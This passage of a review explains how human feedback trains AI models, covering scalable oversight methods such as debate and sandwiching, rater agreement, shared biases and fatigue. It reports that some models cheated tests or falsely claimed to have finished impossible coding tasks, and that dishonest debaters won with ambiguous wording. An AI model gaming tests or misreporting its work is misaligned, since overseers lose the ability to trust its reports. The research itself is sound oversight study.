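Irving and Askell also hoped to choose and train better raters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals, kept doing so for years and improved with practice. Irving and Askell wanted to look for "superjudges" in the same way. They thought training a very capable AI might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. Campaigns to collect human judgements have since reached the lower end of that range, but nobody knows how many superjudges could be hired.

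Irving also co-authored the current version of this argument, *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026). It lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: judgement that is biased and depends on context, values that people dispute, limited attention and throughput, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to verify the work. Hiring more raters raises throughput, and hiring specialists helps with verification as long as the work is within their ability to check. Spending more helps much less with the other three. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that the central task is to amplify human judgements so that they stay reliable on work beyond unaided human expertise. Most researchers call this scalable oversight, though *Human-AI Complementarity*, from Google DeepMind, calls it amplified oversight.

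### Critiques, smaller tasks and debates

The simplest kind of help is a critique. A second model reads the output and lists possible flaws, and the rater checks the list before choosing. If the list includes a crash on empty files, the rater can run the program on one, which is much easier than finding the bug unaided. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but critic models also list flaws that don't exist. A rater who trusts every criticism will mark down good work.

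Another way to help raters is to break the task into parts. To judge a summary of a long novel, a rater would have to read the novel. If a model first summarises each chapter, one rater can compare a chapter with its summary, and another can compare the final summary with the chapter summaries. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) calls this by its usual name, amplification. In a related method, recursive reward modelling, a developer trains assistants on tasks that people can judge, and raters then use those assistants to judge harder tasks.

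However, errors accumulate across the parts. If each check is right 98% of the time and the novel has 20 chapters, the chance that every check is right is only 67%. The final summary can also miss that the narrator was lying, even if every chapter summary is accurate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that several correct experiments in AI safety research may rest on the same doubtful assumption, and that existing methods have no good way of combining such correlated evidence.

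Developers can also ask for labels on each step of a solution, which shows where it went wrong. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that this works best in mathematics, where each step often has a checkable answer. Open-ended work by AI agents often has no steps with checkable answers.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, a human rater reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning side. In Irving and Askell's example, the question is where a person should go on holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the Alaska debater has no answer and loses. The rater could pick the winner without knowing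 anything about passports beforehand.

If each side has ten possible replies at every turn, a six-turn debate can go a million different ways, and the rater reads only one of them. Reading one can be enough if the debaters are good at predicting which arguments will win. The debater defending Alaska would have used a stronger objection if there had been one, so the failure of this objection is evidence that the others would have failed too.

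In one early test of debate, two people could see a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the single pixel that each of them revealed at the end. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions, until one pixel was enough to expose the lie. Early theoretical work on debate also assumed that the judge was more limited than the debaters. As *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains, the judge could solve only problems in P, which a computer can solve fairly quickly, while the AI could solve problems in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is far larger. With ideal debaters, that judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

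Human judges make mistakes that the idealised judge does not. Irving and Askell suspected that debate corrects the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies the errors of judges below it, but they did not know whether people are above or below it. In one of their informal trials, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes later experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous wording, or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a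 weak judge can check.

All of these methods depend on a person doing a small check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person questioning a single AI, bases its guarantees on two error rates: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If these are 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time and five independent checks about 1% of the time. But if the 10% comes from a misunderstanding that the person repeats at every check, the claim can still survive about 10% of the time, however many checks there are.

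### Sandwiching and weak-to-strong generalisation

Testing whether help works is hard when nobody knows the right answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way round this that researchers call sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task on which a model knows more than one group of people and less than another. The less expert group supervises the model with the help being tested, and the experimenters use the experts' answers only to score the result. For example, people who cannot program might use AI critiques to judge code, and software engineers would then grade their judgements.

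*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) bases its experimental design on tasks that specialists can do but that unaided people and current general AI systems cannot. The condition about AI matters because people can improve with a model's help and still do worse than the model alone. Suppose non-experts score 55% alone and 75% with help, and experts score 90%, so that help closes 20 points of a 35-point gap. If the model scores 65% by itself, the people and the model do better together than either does alone. If it scores 80%, the developer would get better results by using the model without the people.

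A sandwiching experiment cannot show that a method works on tasks too hard for experts. Researchers have to assume that help which raises novices to the level of experts will also raise experts above that level.

Weak-to-strong generalisation is a way of getting more out of flawed labels without correcting them. The hope is that a strong model already knows how to do the task, so the labels only have to show it which task people want. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by using a small model in place of the human raters. They trained a much larger model on the small model's imperfect labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. Their measure was

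performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

Here the supervisor is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the supervisor's flawed labels, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

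Whether a student model copies the mistakes in its labels probably depends on whether they are random or systematic. It cannot predict random slips, so it tends to learn the rule behind the correct labels. But a strong model could easily learn a consistent error, such as favouring copied sentences. Bowkis and colleagues consider generalisation and scalable oversight the two leading candidates for training AI on work that people judge badly. They worry that generalisation requires developers to predict how training will carry over to the hard task, because nobody can score that task directly.

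### The case for handing over

In *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, Singh (2026) starts from the scarcity of human feedback and asks which kinds are easiest to collect in bulk and whether a computer model could stand in for people. Singh suggests asking people what they value, instead of inferring it from their choices, and letting a machine apply those values.

Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, does this with a list of written principles:

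1. People write the principles, such as an instruction to prefer the less harmful answer.
2. The model answers prompts that invite harmful replies. It then criticises each answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains it to imitate the rewritten answers.
3. The retrained model writes two answers to each of a new set of prompts. An AI judge reads both answers along with a principle and gives the probability that each one fits the principle better.
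4. The developer trains a reward model on these probabilities, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF.

An AI judge's probabilities carry more information than a rater's click. A rater's vote for the first beach-date summary widened the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27. If an AI judge gives that summary an 80% chance of being better, the gap widens in proportion to only 0.07, because 80% is close to the reward model's 73%.

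People still choose the principles, the prompts and the model that judges. In the original version they also supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, since the AI labels covered only harmlessness. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes written principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. The principles also have to be worded carefully, because an AI judge may read an ambiguous word the same way in a hundred thousand comparisons, whereas a hundred human raters would at least read it in different ways.

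Rubrics bring in more expertise. Suppose a user asks which painkiller their father can take for a headache while he is on warfarin, a blood thinner. A pharmacist might write a rubric that gives 5 points for warning that ibuprofen and aspirin raise the risk of bleeding, 3 for suggesting paracetamol and 4 for explaining when a headache needs urgent care. An AI judge checks the answer against each criterion separately. An answer that meets the first two gets 8 points out of 12, and training uses that score as the reward. If the model writes 1,000 answers, the AI judge makes 3,000 checks using the pharmacist's three criteria.

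Unlike a comparison, a rubric records the expert's reasons. But if the pharmacist did not think to list stopping warfarin as an error, an answer could score 12 out of 12 while telling the father to stop taking it, which could be dangerous. Experts therefore have to choose the criteria and their weights, look for bad answers that score well, and make sure the AI judge applies each criterion as they meant it. Singh thinks rubrics have great promise but says that they are not easy to elicit, and that researchers still need to establish whether models guided by them reproduce people's preferences.

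Verifiable rewards need no human or AI judge. A model might write eight programs for the same task, and a computer tests each one, scoring it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two programs pass, the average score is 0.25. A common form of training subtracts this average from each score, so the passing programs get a reward of 0.75 each and the failing ones get −0.25. This makes the model more likely to write programs like the two that passed. In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the tests. A developer can run these checks millions of times, and they give the same result for the same program or proof each time.

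Somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide what the tests should cover, and models can exploit mistakes in those decisions. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Many tasks also have no automatic check. These "fuzzy" tasks, as Bowkis and colleagues call them, include much of what chatbot raters do now, such as deciding whether a reply is appropriately warm.

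In practice, AI judging is much more widely used than methods that help people judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists AI feedback alongside RLHF as something developers often use, whereas *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight methods in production. This difference may only reflect how much cheaper and simpler AI feedback is to run. Companies also keep many of their training methods secret.

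### Where the two sides disagree

One dispute is over how many human errors are shared, because buying more labels corrects only random errors. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from May 2025, treats shared error as a weakness of debate and proposes a way to limit its effect. If people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which, the side attacking a claim may overrule the human answer on up to 1% of questions. A claim then wins only if its supporting argument can withstand that many errors, wherever they occur.

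It is hard to decide which questions the 1% refers to. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards those questions. A reader of the proposal also asked how to measure the error rate without right answers to compare with. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could recheck a sample, or that developers could raise the allowance until it interfered with useful work. Only the expert check would give any evidence of how often people are wrong.

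Automation offers a different remedy for shared errors. Once somebody notices that a rubric rewards copied sentences, the developer can change one line and rescore everything, whereas human judges would have to start again. But training makes such errors harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when developers train a model to win human approval, the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to catch.

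Another dispute is whether assistance improves raters' judgement or only their confidence. UK AISI asks in its agenda whether raters ignore an assistant's advice or follow it uncritically. Suppose the assistant picks the better of two answers 80% of the time. A rater who always agrees with it will also be right 80% of the time, and the labels will be AI feedback that costs as much as human feedback. Good advice is four times as common as bad advice, so to do better than the assistant, the rater has to overrule bad advice at more than four times the rate they overrule good advice. This gets harder as assistants improve. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the rate has to be more than 19 times as high.

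Supporters of debate reply that the form of the help matters, because a single adviser can leave out whatever doesn't suit its case, while an opponent in a debate has a reason to bring it up. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate, whereas a single adviser only made them more confident.

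The two sides also disagree about whether AI judges inherit human faults. These models learned from human writing and often from human labels, so they may favour long or confident answers for the same reasons human raters do. Yeh and colleagues warn of biases and inconsistency in AI feedback, though they also cite a 2025 result in which a weak model's labels matched or beat human ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may not think to look for.

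If a model's faults differ from people's, using both as judges could catch more errors than using either alone. Combining several AI judges may help less, because their errors can be correlated, as they were in Kohli's tests. A judge built from the same model as the system it scores may also miss that system's errors. A developer can recruit raters from many countries and professions, but only a few companies make models strong enough to judge the hardest work.

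## How far raters agree with each other and with themselves

When two people compare the same pair of AI outputs, they usually pick the same one 55% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Agreement depends on the task, the raters and outputs the researchers picked, and how they counted the answers, so a dataset with 75% agreement isn't necessarily better than one with 65%.

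### The early campaigns

Ziegler and colleagues gave their raters short written instructions and about 100 examples that the researchers had labelled themselves. Later, for each of two tasks, two of the researchers picked the best of four texts for 100 items that five raters had already judged. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with raters much less often. The paper's main text gives researcher-rater agreement as 38% for cheerful stories and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts. Its appendix gives 44% and 38% instead, and reports the 38% and 46% as agreement between raters.

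On either set of figures, the raters and the researchers meant different things by quality. Raters preferred the trained model's copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, which worried the researchers.

Stiennon and colleagues tried to close this gap. They made many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a few raters, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters practised on a shared set of posts, and for some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. On one set of comparisons, these raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time.

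In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors after testing how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening didn't raise agreement, and it may have lowered it, since a person alert to how different groups would react has more reasons to hesitate.

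Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it selected them by how well they wrote to the model, without checking their labels. The company hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. At one stage, however, about 20 people produced 80% of the data. Raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor.

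The table converts these rates to kappa, assuming that people choosing at random would pick each option equally often.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Rough kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers | 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Rater and researcher | 4 | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
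| Stiennon and colleagues | Rater and researcher | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two raters | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Rater and researcher | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

Agreement among researchers, corrected for chance (kappa), was about the same in 2019 and 2020, which suggests that the two teams' tasks were about equally hard. Kappa between raters and researchers rose from somewhere between 0.17 and 0.28 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020. Close management probably explains much of that increase, but the 2020 team also kept the raters who agreed with it, which would have raised kappa somewhat on its own.

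### Agreement on newer tasks

Agreement is lowest when people judge emotional or rhetorical effects. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time. *AttuneBench* (2026) had three people compare AI replies in emotional conversations. They agreed 57.6% of the time on average, and one pair agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. Those two differed most in age, gender and mental health, but three people are too few to show that these differences caused the disagreement.

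Ordinary instructions to a chatbot produce more agreement. For *HREF* (2024), researchers hired 16 of the 50 people they tested on ten easy comparisons. Their average agreement rate was 67%. It ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task, even though everyone had been screened in the same way. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care conversations and reached a kappa of 0.52. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) had three people compare 100 pairs on four fixed criteria. All three gave the same label to 70 of the pairs, and kappa was 0.71.

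Raters can disagree more when they score a single response than when they compare responses. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants. The agreement between each worker's score and the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected both scores and comparisons of aesthetic quality. One rater's scores averaged 2.3 out of 5 and another's averaged 3.65. The share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. Raters' rankings were more alike when they compared items directly.

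All of these figures are far below the 0.89 that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported for one of the largest public sets of human comparisons. NVIDIA released the set, which has 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

A single set of labels can give several different agreement rates. In *DramaGrow* (2026), five people judged the same 96 pairs of AI-written drama scripts. All five agreed on 54 pairs, or 56%. Two raters picked at random agreed about 77% of the time. On average, 86% of the raters chose the most popular answer for a pair.

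Agreement also depends on which outputs are compared. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers from about 65% of the time, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient raters on the easiest. A hard pair was two varied samples from one model, and an easy pair was a weaker model's summary and one written by a person. Agreement could therefore fall as a model improves and its answers become more alike, even if the raters are as good as before. These figures exclude comparisons where the rater or the researcher was indifferent.

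HelpSteer3's high kappa is largely due to filtering. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. If raters had only two options, any five labels would include at least three that match, so keeping the three that agreed most would give perfect agreement even if raters chose at random. HelpSteer3's scale has six options, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

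HelpSteer3's kappa is weighted, which means it penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Suppose two raters give identical scores on three quarters of the answer pairs, and on the rest one says A is slightly better (−1) while the other says B is slightly better (+1). An ordinary kappa for which answer won would be about 0.5, but with scores as spread out as HelpSteer3's, the weighted kappa would be about 0.87. This weighting makes sense if large disagreements do the most harm. But most reward models train only on which answer won, so for them a slight preference in the wrong direction is as wrong as a strong one.

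### Asking the same people again

Figures for self-agreement are rarer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better.

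These numbers are rough. Even if the 75 judgements were independent, the margin of error on the 68% figure would be about 11 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some of the 24 changes may also have been mild, since moving to "about the same" counted as a change. On the other hand, the participants, unlike hired raters, knew exactly what they had meant by each question, and some probably still remembered their first answers after three days.

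In 2023, Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues repeated items in a hate-speech labelling task and found that people agreed with themselves less than researchers usually assume. Ghafouri and colleagues found people who gave very different scores to identical replies.

Self-agreement limits how well any reward model can predict a person's next label, but a model can be right more often than the person agrees with themselves. Suppose someone favours one answer in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. If they label each pair twice, their two choices will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts the favoured answer will be right 80% of the time. Suppose instead that the person always picks the same answer on 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 64%. Self-agreement is again 68%, but no model can do better than 68%. The highest accuracy a model can reach for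 someone with 68% self-agreement is therefore between 68% and 80%, depending on how their inconsistency is spread across pairs.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of clear preferences correctly, and describes this as approaching the 73.9% self-agreement on strong preferences. By the same arithmetic, the limit on predicting single labels could be as high as 85%, so the model may have considerable room to improve. Even when that limit is low, a reward model can still learn which answer people favour on average.

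If raters judge independently, two of them cannot, on average, agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. The raters on Stiennon's team agreed with each other 72% of the time, so their self-agreement must have been at least about 72%. The summaries they judged were probably easier to rate consistently than the personal questions in the 2026 study.

A developer who sees 68% self-agreement cannot tell from that number what is wrong. Liu and colleagues model the rate as

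self-agreement = 1/2 + attention × (1 − uncertainty)/2

where attention is the share of items the rater considers carefully, and uncertainty is the share of those on which the rater would still guess. A rater who considers 36% of the items and never wavers gets 68%. So does a rater who considers every item and has no firm view on 64% of them. Liu and colleagues recommend repeated items as a check on effort, on the assumption that careful raters rarely change their minds. If careful people often do, a company that pays by consistency will penalise honest raters on hard items.

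### Length, headings, links and flattery

Inconsistency does less harm than a bias that many raters share. The best-documented shared bias is a preference for length. Stiennon and colleagues used human feedback to train models to summarize posts. Raters preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after an adjustment for length. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only on examples. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

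*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used 12 features of the answers to predict 291 clear preferences, and the strongest predictors were the number of headings and the length. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a difference in headings one standard deviation larger than average raises the chance of being preferred from 50% to about 66%, and the same increase for length raises it to about 64%. The relevance of the stored facts to the question, which was closer to the study's main subject, had a smaller effect, raising the chance to about 60%. The researchers did not add headings to randomly chosen answers, so the effect may partly come from better answers having more headings.

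Raters don't always prefer longer responses. In *HelpSteer2*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness score was only 0.08. The correlation between wordiness and helpfulness scores was 0.06, down from 0.26 in the dataset's predecessor. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that wordiness influenced raters less. But responses in HelpSteer2 were also three times as long as those in its predecessor, and extra words may add less to an answer that is already long.

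Raters seem to have little bias towards whichever answer comes first. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read the answers they were comparing, found no significant preference for either position. In HelpSteer3 the average score was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, where negative scores favour the first response. The average for computer code was −0.128, which is small but too large to be chance, and could be due to the better models having appeared first more often. Developers can shuffle the order to offset any such bias. According to Lambert, the opening words of an answer also have too much influence on the choice, which shuffling doesn't fix.

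Raters can also prefer an answer because it sounds authoritative. Tom Hosking and colleagues showed in 2023 that a text's assertiveness affected how many factual errors people noticed in it. Anthropic saw something similar in its 2022 campaign. It had told raters that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking. The company had not expected raters to do much fact-checking, and its reward model would have learned that a link makes an answer better whether or not the page exists.

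The main study of flattery, also from 2023, is by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They analysed Anthropic's public comparisons and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views. They also found that people sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. In Anthropic's campaign, the raters were the users, so they were judging answers addressed to them. Lambert asks whether somebody else should judge, to avoid rewarding flattery. But a second person would know less about what the user wanted, and long conversations would be impractical if the user had to wait for that person to pick each reply.

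### What raises agreement

Raters agree more when a vague question is split into clearer ones. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking raters for one overall preference with asking separately which answer was more helpful and which was safer. Agreement between raters was 61.65% on the overall question, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Separate questions also increased raters' agreement with the researchers. With separate questions, a rater comparing a helpful but risky answer with a safe but useless one doesn't have to decide how much safety matters. The developer decides that later for all the ratings, when it combines the two scores.

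Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst will often still agree that both flaws are real.

The largest reported gain in agreement is in HelpSteer2, where the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. For coherence it rose from 0.169 to 0.428. Wang and colleagues clarified how their guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as an unclear request. They also added two raters when the first three disagreed strongly, kept the three labels that agreed most, and removed raters who often disagreed with others, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the first gain in helpfulness, from 0.465 to 0.706, came from better instructions. The second gain, to 0.791, came entirely from dropping the 10% of items on which raters still disagreed most. By the end, the team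 and its supplier had discarded about half of all labels.

Letting raters declare a tie has mixed results. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some raters never used the option and others used it for up to a quarter of pairs, and those who used it more agreed less with the group. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, ties made up 41% to 53% of each rater's labels, yet agreement was high, possibly because raters had fixed criteria for calling a tie and so weren't just using it to avoid a hard choice.

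If the test-retest figures are correct, strength ratings help to identify unreliable labels, but people use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3, most scores from one supplier's raters were near "better", while scores from the other supplier's raters clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first supplier had trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, though the second group may also have had easier prompts. Stiennon and colleagues accounted for such differences by finding, for each rater, the level of confidence above which the rater agreed with researchers 80% of the time. They still found that a reward model did better with the low-confidence labels than without them.

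Collecting several labels per item helps, but only to a limited extent. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have reached 81% if the raters had been independent and each had matched the researchers 72% of the time on every item. The shortfall could come from errors the raters shared, from pairs that are hard for everyone, or from inconsistency among the researchers. The team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

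Leaving out the workers with poorer agreement did not improve Stiennon's reward model. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people want a robot to take, instead gives more weight to participants who answer 20 repeated scenarios consistently. This avoids penalizing people for having unusual tastes. But a person who always picks the longest answer will be perfectly consistent, so the method can increase the influence of a shared bias.

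The alternative is to have experts check each rater's work, but this takes a lot of checking. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three public datasets where most comparisons were close, an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 items per rater to distinguish a careful rater from one who guesses on a tenth or a fifth of the items. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company checks them weekly, experts would have to inspect 10% to 50% of all the labels.

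### Agreement and good judgement

Raters can agree closely on a bad rule, so higher agreement is an improvement only if it comes from noticing more of what matters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* offers a little evidence that careful reading contributes to agreement. Raters who agreed were more likely to have reread the text. Those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more, probably because the choice was hard. Rereading may simply be easier when the answers are short and clear, so the study doesn't show that making raters reread would improve their labels.

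The researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons that they had discussed. In some discussions, one person presumably pointed out a false statement that the other had missed, but in others one person may simply have given in to the more stubborn one, which would raise the figure just as much.

Another way to judge labels is to test the reward models trained on them. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same base model on HelpSteer2 and on Anthropic's much larger 2022 dataset, then tested both versions on a benchmark called RewardBench. The HelpSteer2 version scored 88.8% and the other scored 73.9%. This supports the case for fewer, cleaner labels, but HelpSteer2 also contained answers from newer models, and its reward model learned from scores on five qualities while the other learned from comparisons. The HelpSteer3 team has since criticised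 RewardBench because its questions contain accidental clues, such as correct mathematical answers that are formatted differently from wrong ones.

Stiennon's team found that filtering its data generally made its reward model less accurate. The team had already trained its raters closely, so the labels it removed probably still held useful information. Filtering also removes the pairs that people find hardest to agree on, but the reward model still has to score similar answers when it is used for training.

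The most direct test of the raters' consensus is to check it against something they did not decide. Ziegler's team did this on a small scale by checking the accuracy of 30 summaries from each model for both Reddit posts and news articles. On Reddit posts, 26 of the 30 copied summaries that raters liked so much were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained only on human-written summaries. On news articles, the figures were 29 and 19. The raters had been right that the copied summaries were more truthful, although the researchers had not wanted the model to summarise by copying.

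## Fatigue and loss of attention

A rater who reads every answer closely in the morning may be skimming by late afternoon, and the reward model is trained on both sets of labels. An agreement rate for the whole campaign does not show this decline because it averages over all of each rater's hours.

Tiredness builds up within a session and goes away with rest. Boredom builds up over weeks of similar work, and a night's sleep doesn't cure it. Distress comes from the material, such as accounts of suicide or child abuse, and can last long after the shift ends.

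Fatigue, boredom and distress could affect labels differently. A tired rater may stop reading before reaching the mistake in the second answer. A bored rater may give the same label over and over, or choose by length and headings, which takes only a glance. A distressed rater may rush to get an item off the screen, or grow so used to such material that it no longer seems harmful. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one person said that whether they called a tweet hate speech could depend on their mood that day. Another could work on other tasks without stopping, but had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech.

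Comparisons can be tiring too. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people compared pairs of robot behaviours for half an hour. They made about 41 comparisons each, or one every 44 seconds, and reported severe fatigue.

If inattentive raters guess at random, the developer can compensate by collecting more labels. Inattentive raters do more harm if they all share the same habit. Suppose that 80% of attentive raters prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, wrong one, but that on 40% of comparisons raters just pick the longer answer. The short answer then wins only 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8), and the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher, however many labels the developer buys.

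A developer may not notice the errors that tired raters make. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters failed to detect when their stated preferences were swapped, and that the resulting errors in the labels made no visible difference to the usual measures of a reward model's quality. People can miss such a swap without being tired, but the result suggests that those measures would not reveal the effects of tiredness either.

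### Ten weeks of Setswana tweets

A labelling campaign in South Africa recorded the exact time of every label, so its data can be checked for signs of fatigue. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements. Each student then labelled seven batches of 500 on their own schedule, without access to the others' labels.

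Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this corresponds to a fall in raw agreement from about 94% to 68%. More than half of the fall in kappa came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Kappa for the whole campaign was 0.76, which is excellent by the usual rules of thumb and does not show the decline.

The students also began to repeat the same label more often. Abdulmumin and colleagues counted runs, unbroken sequences of the same label from one person. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two of the three students also produced more runs of at least five labels from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement was falling fastest. The researchers interpret this as a sign that both were labelling automatically.

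However, attentive raters produce runs too. If tweets arrive in random order, the average run length is about 1/(1 − S), where S is the chance that two random tweets have the same label. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so S is 0.38 and the expected run length is 1.6. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would give 1.85 even if the rater never lost concentration. All three students saw the same tweets, so the mix of tweets can't explain why the trend was weaker in one student. But a student who had come to see more tweets as neutral would also have produced longer runs. Labels can also depend on the previous item for other reasons. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear evidence in three datasets that giving one label can make a person more or less likely to give it again next.

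Labelling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, while kappa held steady. When kappa dropped sharply in the fifth batch, speed had already levelled off. The students also spent about the same time on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on.

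The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways. They recommend that everyone finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours.

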